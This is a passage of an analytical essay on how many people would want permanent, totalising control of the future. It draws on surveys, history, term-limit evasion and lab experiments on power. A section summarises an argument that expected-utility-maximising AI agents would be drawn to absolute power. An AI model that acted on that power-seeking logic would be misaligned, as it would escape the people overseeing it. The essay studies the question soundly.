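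That conclusion is about what people tolerate when they judge an event described to them, and it doesn't show that they would do the same. Kertzer, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *If Abortions Aren't Safe, Neither Are You*, found in a nationally representative survey that Americans see violent tactics as fundamentally different from conventional protest, even in the dispute over abortion. So someone who marches against a law every week isn't necessarily close to attacking anyone.

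Surveys can also exaggerate support for violence. In *Current research overstates American support for political violence* (2022), the political scientist Sean Westwood and colleagues found that inattentive respondents and vague questions had inflated earlier results. After correcting for both problems, they estimated support at 2.9%, compared with a median of 18.5% in earlier research. If other surveys of extreme views have the same problems, their estimates of how many people would use force for an ideal could be several times too high.

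Strong convictions can also help people resist someone else's ideal. Skitka and colleagues report that people with moral convictions are less willing to defer to authorities or go along with a majority. When the US Supreme Court ruled on assisted suicide, people's moral convictions about the issue were a better predictor of whether they accepted the ruling than their earlier opinion of the court. People who won't compromise would be hard to unite under one creed unless they all already held it.

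### One government for the whole world

Support for a world government might seem to be evidence that many people want a single order for everyone. For *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?* (2024), Ghassim and Pauli asked more than 42,000 people about the idea between 2017 and 2021, in 17 countries that contain 54% of the world's population.

They randomly divided the respondents in each country into groups and described a different world government to each group. One group read only about "a world government". Other groups read that it would be democratic, that it would deal only with global issues such as climate change, poverty and peace, or both. In 2021, some versions named the coronavirus pandemic as the global issue. Respondents chose one of six answers from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support", with no neutral option.

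| Version of world government | Support, counting countries equally | Support, weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| No description | 48% | 58% |
| Democratic | 67% | 71% |
| Limited to global issues | 66% | 69% |
| Limited to global issues such as the pandemic | 64% | 69% |
| Democratic and limited to global issues | 69% | 72% |
| Democratic and limited to global issues such as the pandemic | 72% | 74% |

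Ghassim and Pauli expected the version without a description to be the least popular, because the phrase "world government" can suggest a global tyranny. They left that version vague so that people could read their own hopes and fears into it. A respondent who hoped for a world under his own religion could have imagined that.

The democratic versions promised that people worldwide would be represented through free and fair elections or in other ways, and this raised support for a world government by 19 percentage points. Supporters of these versions accept that billions of other people may outvote them, so they want a share of control. If most supporters had been hoping to impose an ideal, adding democracy would have reduced support, because they could lose elections to people who reject that ideal.

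The limit to global issues supports the same conclusion. National governments would have kept control of everything else, so the world government could not decide how people worship or bring up their children. When the proposal was described as both democratic and limited, 17% strongly supported it and 9% strongly opposed it, compared with 9% and 19% when it had no description.

The averages could still hide a small number of people who want a world government only if it is undemocratic. Each person saw just one version, so the experiment can't identify them. They would be among the 48% who supported the version without a description, along with many others who assumed it would be democratic.

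Some supporters may also have expected their own side to gain. Support was higher in countries with large populations, and Ghassim and Pauli suggest that people there may expect to have more influence in a democratic world government. But support was higher in poorer, weaker and less free countries too. About three-quarters of people in countries that are not fully free supported a democratic world government limited to global issues, compared with just under two-thirds in free countries. People with little say over their own government have an obvious reason to want a world government that would listen to them.

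The United States was the only country where no version won a majority. *New Oxford/Dublin research*, the two researchers' summary on EJIL: Talk!, reports that 45% of Americans supported the democratic, limited version and 24% strongly opposed it. Nearly a third of the American sample skipped the question. Americans seem to have worried about what a world government could do to them, even though they might have expected their country to dominate it.

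None of the versions specified how long the world government would last or whether people could later abolish it. The wide support for it is therefore evidence that many people would accept a common authority for common problems, but it is little evidence of what they want for the distant future.

### Ideological fanaticism

People who would do anything for an ideal are the most likely to want it to govern everyone forever. Althaus and his co-authors define ideological fanatics by three traits: absolute certainty, a belief that people are either good or irredeemably evil, and a willingness to use any means, including violence. They estimate that 500 million to one billion people, or 6–12% of humanity, could fit this definition.

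They reached this range by adding up rough figures for each ideology: around 400 million radical Muslims, 200–250 million Christian fundamentalists, 50–400 million extreme nationalists, and 5–50 million radical communists and other left-wing extremists. They then allowed for overlap. They call the result highly uncertain and say it depends heavily on how strictly one defines these groups.

Some of the evidence behind the estimate is weak. For American Christians, it relies on a survey in which about a fifth of adults agreed that God has called Christians to exercise dominion over all areas of American society. Someone can agree with this without wishing to harm anyone, and Pew, using a stricter test, found that only 6% of Americans were religious nationalists. Elsewhere the estimate is based on support for violence, which surveys may overstate.

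Fanaticism also differs from a totalising desire. A nationalist who would kill to drive another people out of one province is a fanatic by this definition, but he may have no ambitions beyond that province. Someone who wanted to make a gentle creed permanent and compulsory for everyone might hate nobody. So the 6–12% is not strictly an upper limit, although probably only a small part of that group combines a universal ideal with a readiness to impose it permanently.

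Fanatics may be harder to satisfy than selfish people. Althaus and his co-authors argue that ordinary people compromise and accept what is good enough, whereas a fanatic may find no victory complete enough. A selfish person might be content with one galaxy, but a person who thinks his ideal should hold everywhere has a reason to care about every other galaxy too. The paper notes that benevolent moral views also give people a reason to care about every galaxy, which isn't a fault in itself. The danger comes when someone with an unlimited ideal is also certain of it and lacks moral restraint.

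Readers of the essay *Long term risks from ideological fanaticism* disputed who should count as a fanatic. In the comments, an Indonesian scholar argued that danger also comes from confident worldviews that seem reasonable and universal to the people who hold them. The scholar pointed to the anti-communist killings of between 500,000 and a million people in Indonesia in 1965–66, which the United States encouraged while presenting liberal democracy as a model for the world. One of the essay's authors replied that the killings stemmed from fanatical anti-communism and violated liberal principles.

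Another reader asked whether this defence was too easy, since Marxists say the same about crimes committed in the name of communism. The author answered that liberal governments had to hide such actions from their own public, and that a free press and elections can correct them, whereas Marxist-Leninist doctrine calls for concentrating power in one party. This is a good reason to expect liberal societies to do less harm, but it does not show that they contain fewer people who would impose an ideal on others. A count of only religious, nationalist and communist fanatics will miss those who would force freedom or progress on people who don't want it.

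A third reader warned that concern for the long-term future could itself produce fanatics. A dogmatic person who thinks the future is almost infinitely valuable may conclude that any means are justified now. The author shared this worry. Syropoulos and his colleagues found that, among ordinary Americans, concern for future generations is almost unrelated to willingness to harm some people for the greater good, but a few dogmatic people would hardly affect that result.

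### Wanting it made permanent

Hardly any surveys ask people whether they want to stop later generations from changing an order they favour. Althaus and his co-authors come closest with a six-country survey on punishment, which included a question about whether people would create a system that makes those who deserve it feel unbearable pain for ever.

The results cover the 1,084 of 3,082 respondents who met the criteria for inclusion. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 7–11% of these participants agreed with the statement, chose "forever" when asked separately how long the worst people should suffer, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserved it. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 16–23% did all three.

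If the answers are sincere, a disturbing number of people would create a terrible punishment that never ended. But the answers came from online samples and concerned a situation few participants can have thought about before, and the researchers hope that participants would not act on them. Wanting to punish wicked people forever is also different from wanting everyone to live by one ideal forever. The survey shows that some people are not deterred by permanence, but it does not show how many would want to make a whole social order permanent.

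The clearer historical cases of people who wanted permanence are mostly rulers. After Qin Shi Huang conquered his last rival in 221 BC and became the First Emperor of China, he decreed that his successors should be called the Second Emperor, the Third Emperor and so on for ten thousand generations. He imposed one script and one set of weights and measures, ordered the burning of books that scholars could use to criticise him, and sent expeditions to find a drug that would keep him alive. The historian Sima Qian, who recorded this about a century later, served the dynasty that replaced Qin's and may have made the emperor look worse than he was.

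The First Emperor wanted his order to last indefinitely and to prevail over every other. It is less clear whether he wanted it to cover the whole world, since he claimed to rule all under heaven but also built walls against peoples to the north.

His soldiers had more limited aims. *The Book of Lord Shang*, a work on government associated with Qin, lists a higher rank, farmland and a plot for a house as the reward for taking the head of an armoured enemy. Soldiers can conquer an empire for such rewards without any of them caring about the ten-thousandth emperor. The emperor's subjects did not defend his plan for long either. In 209 BC, a year after his death, rain delayed a group of conscripts on their march, and they rebelled because, according to Sima Qian, they faced execution for arriving late. The revolt spread, and the dynasty collapsed about 15 years after its founding.

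Hitler declared in 1934 that Germany would have no other revolution for the next thousand years, a period far beyond the lives of anyone's grandchildren. Historians disagree about whether he meant to stop at Europe or to dominate the world. Where he held power, he forced people to live by his ideology and denied many of them the right to live.

Many of Hitler's supporters had more immediate goals. The Nazi party's best result in a fully free election was 37% of the vote in July 1932, when millions of Germans were unemployed and the party's posters promised work and bread. Party membership roughly tripled within months of Hitler becoming chancellor in 1933, which suggests that many new members joined to help their careers.

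Early members were more committed. In 1934, the sociologist Theodore Abel offered a prize for the best life story by someone who had joined before Hitler took power, and received several hundred. The writers described the defeat of 1918, their fear of communism, their hatred of Jews, their longing for national unity and their devotion to Hitler. They wrote under a dictatorship, for a contest the party had approved, so they had good reason to sound like true believers. Their stories show that many ordinary members shared the ideology, but not how many cared whether it would last a thousand years.

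Althaus and his co-authors write that followers of such movements are often ordinary people looking for meaning and certainty, while some are conformists and some are cynical opportunists. They guess that only 5–25% of the Chinese Communist Party's more than 100 million members are true believers, and cite a survey in which 40% of members believed in feng shui, which contradicts Marxist materialism.

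Followers' support therefore greatly overstates how many people want one ideal to govern for ever. But that support still matters, because a leader can get a long way towards a permanent order even if few of the people who help him want it to be permanent. A German who voted for the Nazis because he wanted work helped them as much as one who wanted a thousand-year Reich.

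## What people would want if control were within reach

None of the people who answered these surveys, set up these trusts or joined these movements had a real chance of controlling the long-term future. A critic can use this against the claim that very few people want to:

1. Nobody today can gain lasting control of civilisation.
2. People tend not to form desires for things they cannot have.
3. So the scarcity of the desire today says little about how many people would want such control if they could have it.

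The conclusion is about conditional desires, meaning those people would have if what they desired were within reach, whether or not they have them now. In 1900, hardly anyone wanted to spend a fortnight on a beach on another continent, and a survey of holiday plans would not have predicted that millions of people would want to once air travel became cheap.

The claim that nobody can gain lasting control holds for now, since rulers die and cannot bind their successors. But people's desires depend on what they think is possible. The First Emperor of China planned for ten thousand generations, so he presumably thought his order could last that long. Most people don't believe they could achieve anything like that, so the objection depends mainly on whether people don't want what they cannot have.

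### Why the desire might be hidden

In Plato's *Republic*, a character called Glaucon tells a story about a ring that makes its wearer invisible. A shepherd who serves the king of Lydia finds the ring, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne. Glaucon says that a just man and an unjust man would end up behaving the same way if each had such a ring, because people are just only out of fear of getting caught.

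Glaucon doesn't claim to believe this. He wants Socrates to refute it, and Socrates spends much of the dialogue arguing that a tyrant's life is miserable and that a wise person would act justly even with the ring. The story isn't evidence, because Glaucon made up the shepherd's behaviour. But it shows how someone who lives quietly for years, and isn't looking for a ring, can still be a person who would want a throne if he could take it.

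Thomas Hobbes gives a different reason in chapter 11 of *Leviathan* (1651). He says all people have a restless desire for more and more power, which ends only in death. Even those who would be content with moderate power seek more, because they cannot otherwise be sure of keeping what they have. Kings, who have the most power, work to secure it with laws at home and wars abroad.

Hobbes adds that once kings have made themselves secure, some want fame from new conquests, but others want ease and pleasure, or admiration for their skill in some art. So even in his account, only some secure rulers want to keep expanding.

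Bertrand Russell thought almost everyone would like unlimited power. In *Power* (1938), he contrasts people with animals such as the boa constrictor, which eats and then sleeps until it is hungry again. People can imagine more than they have, so some of their desires have no limit. He writes that every man would like to be God if it were possible, and that a few find it hard to admit that it isn't. If he is right, conquerors are unusual because they try to get such power.

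However, Russell also thought that the love of power was much stronger in some people than in others, and that motives such as the love of ease restrained it. Someone who would like to be God might still prefer a comfortable life to the work of gaining power.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster explains how a desire can disappear, using the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference. Frustration changes what the fox wants without his choosing or noticing it, and if the grapes came within reach, he might want them again.

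Elster distinguishes this from learning. Someone who has lived in a city and prefers the countryside knows what she is turning down, so she probably won't change her mind when a cheap flat becomes available. Hardly anyone has ruled a country, let alone the world, so few people's indifference to ruling comes from experience.

These accounts don't all support the objection in the same way. Elster's fox no longer wants the grapes, whereas Russell's ordinary man still wants to be God but has given up on it. Many people want things they know they can't have, such as seeing a dead parent again or never growing old. Elster himself points out that some people want things more because they are out of reach. So the fact that few people seem to wish they could rule the world is some evidence that few would want to if they could, though it is weak evidence if most of them have never thought about it.

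People can also want something less once it is within reach. A person may enjoy imagining revenge on a former employer but be horrified if somebody offers to carry it out. Similarly, some people who daydream about ruling the world might turn down the chance if they had to decide what happens to real strangers.

### When it is rational to seek absolute power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) studied a mathematical version of the same question. He wrote about AI systems whose goals we don't know, but his argument applies to any agent that maximises expected utility. Such an agent gives every outcome a score, multiplies each score by the outcome's probability, and chooses the option with the highest total.

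In Tarsney's model, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or make them more likely. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever it wants, an agent with absolute power can get the outcome it likes best, so no situation could be better for it. Tarsney concludes that absolute or nearly absolute power would tempt most agents in the model, unless they already expect something very good without it or would have to give up a lot to seek it.

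A simple calculation shows how much these exceptions matter. Suppose that a woman's best possible outcome scores 1 and her worst scores 0. She expects a score of s if she leads an ordinary life, and f if she tries to gain absolute power and fails. If her chance of success is p, she does better by trying when

p + (1 − p)f > s, or p > (s − f)/(1 − f).

If failure means prison and scores 0.1, the chance of success she needs depends on how good her ordinary life is.

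| Score of her ordinary life | Chance of success she needs |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 22% |
| 0.6 | 56% |
| 0.9 | 89% |
| 0.99 | 99% |

The objection is hard to dismiss because a woman who refuses to gamble her comfortable life for absolute power can still want it. She would try for it, however small her chance, if failing left her no worse off. She would also accept it as a gift, unless her life was already perfect.

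Her score for an ordinary life depends on whether her preferences are satiable. If a good home, friends and interesting work would give her nearly everything she wants, her score might be 0.99. If she has a linear preference for happy lives, or for statues of herself, her best outcome fills every galaxy she can reach with them, and an ordinary life scores almost zero. If absolute power were within reach, people with linear preferences would therefore have by far the strongest reason to seek it.

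Tarsney points out that his result applies much less to a world like ours, where even the most powerful people have no hope of absolute power, and where seeking power is dangerous and rules out a quiet private life. This supports the critic's view that people's restraint today is weak evidence of what they would do if they had a real chance at such power.

The model leaves out the possibility that people may dislike seizing power in itself, which matters a great deal in humans. Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, we should think it as likely to be drawn to power as averse to it. But we know that people value their own freedom and resent bullies, and that many would be ashamed to become one. Someone who feels this strongly enough would not think absolute power worth taking by force, whatever the odds of success.

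A person can also have absolute power in this sense without overruling anyone. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who are so meek that each would go along with whatever topping another suggested. Each friend has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody is worse off. Similarly, a person could accept absolute power over the world and then leave everyone alone, or use it once to end a war. She would have wanted control without having a totalising desire, because she did not want her will to prevail on everything for ever.

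### Distrust as a reason to take control

In an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes how people who wouldn't enjoy ruling might still come to want control. He starts with people who deeply distrust whatever they don't control, and who don't expect nature, markets or evolution to produce anything good unless somebody steers them. Carlsmith thinks this distrust can easily become a wish to control everything, because whatever remains uncontrolled still looks like a threat.

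His main example is the writer Scott Alexander, who fears that unrestrained competition will gradually destroy art, love and everything else people value, because whoever sacrifices these things gains an advantage over those who don't. Alexander's solution is to put a "Gardener" in charge of the universe to protect human values. He says he doesn't want the job, but wouldn't object if somebody offered it to him. Alexander has therefore stated a conditional desire for control, motivated by fear for what he loves.

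Carlsmith also explains why the desire might grow as technology improves. Today a modest person can say that somebody wiser should be in charge. But if technology let anyone become as wise and well informed as they liked, she could be as competent as Abraham Lincoln, and the two would differ only in what they cared about. Most people trust their own values more than a stranger's, so she would lose one of her best reasons for letting someone else decide.

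He does not think people should follow this reasoning to its conclusion, and he points to the many ethical and political traditions that grew out of disasters caused by people who wanted too much control. He also says that someone who would accept power if it had no downsides, including moral ones, is very different from someone who is trying to become a dictator, though the objection tends to treat them as the same. He adds that it can sound odd to say the first person wants power at all.

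The fear he describes is close to the one in *Leviathan*, but harder to calm. Hobbes's moderate man needs protection from his neighbours, which a reliable government can provide, but a person who distrusts everything outside her control will distrust the government too.

### Whether holding power changes what people want

If people's desires adapt to what they have, those who receive power should come to value it more than those who don't. In *Incumbency, Generosity and the Valuation of Power*, Foster, Nagler and Thornton (2021) tested this with 128 students in Sydney. They used the dictator game, in which one player (the dictator) decides how much money to give another (the receiver), who must accept the decision. The instructions called the roles "rectangle" and "circle" so that the word "dictator" would not affect behaviour.

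Every student played both roles, dictator and receiver, in five practice rounds. Before the final round, the computer randomly assigned each student a role and let them trade. Receivers stated the most they would pay to become dictator, and dictators stated the least they would accept to give the role up. Since the roles were assigned by chance, the two groups should have valued being dictator about equally.

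Dictators asked for about A$4 to A$5 more for the role than receivers would pay, a large gap in a game where students started the final round with A$12 or A$24. All the students had been dictators before, so the receivers knew what the role was like, and holding it seems to have made people value it more.

The effect may have little to do with power, though. People also ask more for mugs, pens and chocolate bars they own than others will pay, which economists call the endowment effect. The dictator also controls her own earnings, so the prices don't measure only an intrinsic desire for power. But a ruler who clings to office because of the endowment effect is still hard to remove.

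The gap was nearly 60 cents smaller for every extra dollar students had given away on average in the practice rounds. Generous dictators asked for about as much as other dictators to give up the role, but generous receivers would pay more than other receivers to get it. Students who said that most people can be trusted valued the role slightly less, which fits the idea that distrust makes people want control, although this result was only marginally significant.

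Foster and colleagues also found a sign that people may overestimate how power will feel. Students who imagined being dictator seemed to expect to feel more powerful than those who knew they would have the role. If this is true of larger kinds of power, some people who would accept control might find that they don't enjoy it, though they might still keep it.

Other experiments have looked at how power changes people's behaviour. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) let students in Switzerland divide money between themselves and their followers. In the first study, 162 leaders each made one decision. Compared with the default division, a selfish option gave the leader 50 more points and cost the followers 60 points in total. Some leaders had three followers instead of one, and some could also choose an option that gave them 150 extra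 points and cost their followers 180.

Leaders with one follower and no extra options had a 39% chance of choosing selfishly. Having either more followers or more options raised this to about 60%, and having both raised it to 78%.

The second study tested whether gaining power leads people to break their own standards. Before anyone knew who would lead, Bendahan and colleagues asked the students what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3% chose the selfish option. The leaders then made 15 decisions each, and some received more power after the fifth decision and again after the tenth. Among leaders who had rejected the selfish option beforehand, 47% of those who gained no extra power never chose it in the last ten decisions, compared with 19% of those who gained power.

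People who scored higher on an honesty questionnaire behaved better at first, but gaining power changed their behaviour about as much as it changed other people's. Leaders with high testosterone changed more than others. Mead et al. (2018), who build on this finding, stress that not everyone with power misuses it.

The experiments don't show that power itself corrupts people, because the more powerful leaders also faced stronger temptation. Their most selfish option added three times as much to their own payoff as the only selfish option other leaders had. Leaders with three followers could also spread the same 60-point loss over three people, and a student who would not take 60 points from one person might take 20 from each of three.

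The leaders wanted only money, and none of them tried to make their decisions permanent. But the second study weakens any inference from what people say without power to what they would do with it. Even among the less powerful leaders, more than half later did something they had said a responsible leader should not do. If people break their own standards for a few dollars, we should not rely heavily on their word that they would turn down control of the world.

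### Presidents who reach their term limit

Constitutional term limits provide evidence from a decision with much higher stakes. A president who reaches the limit knows what it is like to hold real power and has to decide whether to try to keep it. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) covers 106 countries from 2000 onwards and reports 234 occasions on which a president's final term was due to end, and 60 attempts to get round the limit.

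They report that about a third of the presidents who reached the end of their final term tried to stay in power. The 60 attempts among all 234 presidents come to only about a quarter, presumably because the 234 include some who left office before their terms were due to end. Six of the 60 attempts were meant to help a past or future president rather than the one in office. Outside the world's strongest democracies, the share who tried was about half.

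About two-thirds of the attempts succeeded. Most of the presidents tried to amend the constitution, and others wrote a new one, asked the courts to reinterpret it, delayed elections or installed a successor they hoped to control. None ignored the constitution outright. In 46 of the 60 cases, the leader had first come to power in a democratic election, so most had not shown their ambitions earlier by staging a coup.

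Álvaro Uribe of Colombia had the constitution amended so that he could serve a second term as president, and then tried to get a third. The Constitutional Court stopped him, the only court Versteeg and colleagues found that had blocked a president's attempt to stay in office. When such attempts failed, it was usually because of protests, and courts helped presidents more often than they stopped them.

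Few presidents of strong democracies such as France or the United States try to abolish their term limits, and they would have little hope of succeeding. The contrast with other countries supports the view that people want more power when they can get it. But strong democracies may also elect different kinds of people, or teach them to find the idea shameful. The comparison can't show which explanation is right, because no president has served in both kinds of country.

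Jerry Rawlings, who led Ghana until 2001, later admitted that he had wanted to stay on but had not tried because he knew it would never work. Versteeg and colleagues did not count this as an attempt, so their figures must miss some presidents who wanted to stay. Rawlings is also a counterexample to the premise that people don't desire what they can't have, since he wanted to stay even though he thought it was impossible.

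Other presidents seem to have been less tempted. When supporters of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva proposed changing Brazil's constitution so that he could seek a third term in a row, he dismissed the idea. Mohamed Ould Abdel Aziz of Mauritania had said he was not afraid to change the constitution, and members of his party were petitioning to remove the term limit, but he stepped down.

Presidents sought power and won it, so they are probably far more likely to want to keep it than people in general would be. Most of them also asked only for more years in charge of one country, which falls far short of a totalising desire.

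An attempt to stay in office also doesn't show that a president enjoys power. He may fear that his successor will put him on trial, or believe that only he can keep the country at peace. Paul Kagame of Rwanda presented himself as reluctantly obeying voters when he ran again in 2017, after 98.9% of them had approved the constitutional change that allowed it. An outsider can't tell whether he meant it. Still, the evidence shows that many people with great power will try to keep it when they have a good chance of succeeding, which is enough to make the objection serious.

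### People who would say no

Some people prefer other things to power even when they could have it, so Glaucon's claim that nobody would resist the ring is too strong. The Roman emperor Diocletian gave up his throne in 305, and a later Roman account says that when former colleagues asked him to return, he told them to come and see the cabbages he had grown. Albert Einstein turned down the presidency of Israel in 1952, saying that he lacked the aptitude and experience to deal with people. However, Diocletian had already ruled for 20 years, and Einstein was not turning down much power, since the presidency was largely ceremonial.

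We also have some evidence about ordinary people. About a fifth of participants in the online experiment would pay to avoid choosing for two strangers, and most people in the imaginary lotteries passed up the $100 billion. The lotteries come close to what the critic demands, because people imagined that an otherwise impossible fortune was available to them. Their results weakly suggest that many people would not want more just because they could have it.

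If Hobbes is right about why people seek power, security should make many of them stop. A moderate man who could be sure of keeping what he has would need nothing more. Laws, courts and police exist largely to provide that security, and in well-governed countries most people don't try to dominate their neighbours to feel safe from them.

*Constitutional End Games* (2020), by the legal scholars Rosalind Dixon and David Landau, argues that would-be authoritarian presidents are more likely to obey a term limit that makes them leave office only for a while, because they can still hope to return. A permanent ban gives them more reason to fight. A president who waits to return still wants power but will let others have a turn, which someone with a totalising desire would find much harder.

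Bringing lasting control within reach could destroy people's security. If people learned that one group would soon be able to rule the world permanently, even those with no wish to rule would have to worry about those who did, and some might try to take control first. They could sincerely prefer a world that nobody ruled and still prefer ruling it themselves to living under an enemy for ever.

Such people, however, want a guarantee against domination. If everybody could verify that no group was able to take control, they would have no reason to seek it themselves. They want control only as a means of protection, so their desire could in principle be satisfied. It would become a desire to control everything only if no guarantee could satisfy them, as with a person who distrusts everything she doesn't control.

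Conditional desires also affect behavior differently from ordinary ones. A man who would become addicted to heroin if he tried it does not go looking for heroin, and if he knows this about himself, he has a good reason to avoid it. Similarly, someone who would accept control of the world if it were offered has no reason yet to seek the offer, and someone who suspects that power would corrupt her may support laws that prevent anyone, including her, from gaining it.

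This reply is strong because attempts to gain lasting control have to start with someone who wants it before it is available. If few people do, there will be few attempts, even if many others would accept control once it was within reach. Such conditional desires can therefore be common without doing any harm.

But people can reach power without aiming for it. The shepherd found his ring by accident, and a group might develop a decisive technology for profit or defence and only later see what else it could do. Power can also grow in steps. A president who ran for office to reform the schools may want a second term to finish the job, a third because he no longer trusts his rivals, and finally an end to elections. He never set out to become a dictator, but his wants changed as each step brought the next within reach.

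### How much of the claim survives

The claim that few people want to control the long-term future has several versions, and the objection weakens some more than others. It least affects the version that few people now have a totalising desire for such control and would make serious sacrifices to act on it. This version is about the present, so it could be true even if half of humanity would want control tomorrow. The people with this desire are also the most likely to spend years trying to bring such control about.

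We don't have good reason to believe that few people would accept control if it were free, safe and morally unproblematic. Tarsney's analysis suggests that most agents who simply maximise their expected utility would accept it, and many decent people would say yes in order to prevent wars or cure diseases. But few of these people need have a totalising desire. Most might do some good, make sure that nobody worse could take over, and then want their ordinary lives back. It is much less certain how many would give up control, since the students in Sydney were reluctant to part with even a small amount of power they had received by chance.

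An intermediate claim is that few people would seize and keep permanent control if they had a good chance of success but had to override others to get it. This claim matters most for the future, and the evidence on it is mixed. Many people have moral objections to domination and wants that a good life would satisfy. But most of the Swiss students who gained power broke a standard they had set themselves, and about half of presidents outside the strongest democracies try to stay in office beyond their allotted time. Present evidence makes it reasonable to believe that most people would refuse, but not that only one in a million would accept.

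## Ambition among those who reach power

A desire that only one person in 100,000 has could be much more common among presidents, generals and heads of large companies, because people who seek and win power differ from everyone else. They would also have the best chance of acting on it.

### How selection multiplies a rare trait

Suppose that a share p of the population has some trait, and that the trait multiplies a person's chance of reaching power by k. In a population of N people, pN have the trait and (1 − p)N don't. If someone without the trait has a chance r of reaching power, someone with it has a chance of kr. The powerful will then include about pNkr people with the trait and (1 − p)Nr people without it. N and r cancel out, so the share of powerful people who have the trait is

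pk / (1 − p + pk).

If 1% of people have the trait and it makes them ten times as likely to reach power, about 9% of people in power have it (0.1/1.09). The chance that at least one of ten independently drawn power-holders, a group the size of a small cabinet, has the trait is then about 62%.

If one person in 100,000 has the trait and k is 100, the share among the powerful is about 0.1%. The table adds two more cases and shows the chance that at least one person has the trait in a group of 200, roughly the number of heads of government in the world.

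| Share of population | k | Share of the powerful | At least one of 10 | At least one of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3 | 2.9% | 26% | Almost certain |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 9.2% | 62% | Almost certain |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 0.1% | 1% | 18% |
| 1 in 1 million | 100 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 2% |

These inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured p or k for a totalising desire. When a trait is rare, an error in k matters as much as an error in p. If one person in 100,000 had the desire, k would have to be about 100,000 for half of all powerful people to have it. Selection can easily make a very rare desire more common among powerful people, but it is unlikely to make the desire typical of them.

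A large k is still possible, because people rise in stages. A future prime minister has to run for a seat, win it, rise in her party and become its leader. A trait that only doubled her chances at each of these four stages would multiply her overall chance by 16. But k can also be less than one. If voters or colleagues notice a trait and dislike it, it will be rarer among the powerful than among everyone else.

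The figures for groups also assume that one person's rise to power doesn't affect another's. But rulers appoint people who resemble them, and the same war or revolution can bring many ruthless people to power at once. People with the trait will then tend to appear together, so fewer cabinets will contain one than the figures imply, but those that do will be more likely to contain several.

The formula also leaves out people who develop the desire after they reach power, as some of the presidents who tried to outstay their term limits may have done. Suppose that 0.1% of power-holders already have a totalising desire when they reach power, and that 1% of the rest develop one while in power. The total would be about 1.1%, and even a perfect test of candidates' desires would miss most of these people because they would not have the desire yet.

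### How many people consider running for office

Elections are the most open route to power, so researchers can at least count the people who consider running. Since 2001, the political scientists Jennifer Lawless and Richard Fox have conducted three surveys of Americans in careers that often lead to office. For the first, they approached about 2,000 men and 2,000 women in law, business, education and politics, according to the Batten School's *To run or not to run*.

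In 2001, 59% of the men and 43% of the women surveyed had considered running for office, and the gap was the same size ten years later. In the third survey, in 2021, which used answers from 1,037 men and 1,107 women (Lawless and Fox, 2022), about 60% of the men and 40% of the women had considered it (Axios, 2022). These figures include people who had only thought about running from time to time, according to *Invincible gender gap in political ambition*.

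The idea of running for office is less common among ordinary voters. A July 2026 poll found that 28% of American voters had thought about it (Change Research, 2026). In a survey of 11,610 people in Canada, Denmark, Israel, the Netherlands and Switzerland, only 2.25% said they had thought about it many times (van de Wardt, Bundi and colleagues, 2025, *Too honest and humble to run for office?*).

Most people who reach power have modest ambitions. The United States has about half a million elected officials, and the great majority serve on bodies such as school boards and town councils. A school board candidate may want to keep a local school open, and she accepts that voters can remove her.

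However, the surveys don't set an upper limit on how many people have totalising desires, because elections are not the only route to power. Someone who wanted to rule the world might despise elections and prefer to join the army, found a company or lead a sect.

### Dark personality traits

Psychologists who study the personalities of ambitious people often measure the Dark Triad of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. Some researchers add sadism and call the four traits the Dark Tetrad. People with these traits are the ones most often suspected of wanting to rule others, but none of the traits is itself a desire to control everything.

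Machiavellianism is a tendency to manipulate and deceive people for one's own ends. It describes how someone pursues a goal, and the goal can be small. A salesman who lies to his customers and undermines his colleagues to win a bonus may not want power once he has the money.

Narcissism combines an inflated sense of one's own importance with a strong need for admiration. Of the four traits, it probably comes closest to an unlimited desire, since a narcissist may want everyone to know his name, even after his death. But as long as people admire him, he may not care how they worship, work or raise their children.

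Psychopathy combines boldness and impulsiveness with a lack of empathy and guilt. Impulsive people are poorly suited to planning for the next decade, let alone the next thousand years. But psychopathy makes a person more dangerous by removing the guilt that would stop most people from killing a rival.

Sadists enjoy other people's suffering, but they could find victims by working as prison guards, and they get no pleasure from suffering that happens after they die.

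Counting people with these dark traits gives a rough idea of how many would have few scruples about acting on a totalising desire, but it sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on how many have one. A person can have any of these traits without caring about all of civilisation or the distant future. A gentle believer who would make one creed compulsory for ever might lack them all.

### How common the traits are

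Estimates of how many people are psychopaths vary widely because psychopathy has no natural cutoff, so researchers have to choose one. Most people have a little psychopathy and a few have a lot. An article in The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, argues that it makes more sense to treat psychopathy as a continuum than to treat psychopaths as a distinct group.

The standard instrument for measuring psychopathy is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised. A trained assessor uses an interview and records to score a person 0, 1 or 2 on each of 20 items, and researchers usually count those who score at least 30 out of 40 as psychopaths. Other instruments are self-report questionnaires. In a 2021 review, Ana Sanz-García and colleagues estimated the prevalence of psychopathy among adults at 4.5% across all instruments, but at only 1.2% in studies that used the checklist.

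Some of the checklist's points are for impulsiveness and a lack of realistic goals, which are likely to hold back a career. A cold, patient and organised person might therefore score below the cut-off, even though he would be much more dangerous in high office than an impulsive criminal.

Estimates for narcissistic personality disorder, the clinical form of narcissism, vary even more. In a survey of almost 35,000 American adults, Frederick Stinson and colleagues (2008) found that 6.2% had met the criteria at some point in their lives. Timothy Trull and colleagues (2010) reanalyzed the same interviews, counting a symptom only if it had caused distress or problems in the person's life, and found a rate of about 1%.

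A strict clinical definition of narcissism may be the wrong one for studying powerful people. A narcissist whose vanity has made him rich and admired may feel no distress, so a doctor would have no reason to diagnose him.

### Whether dark traits lead to power

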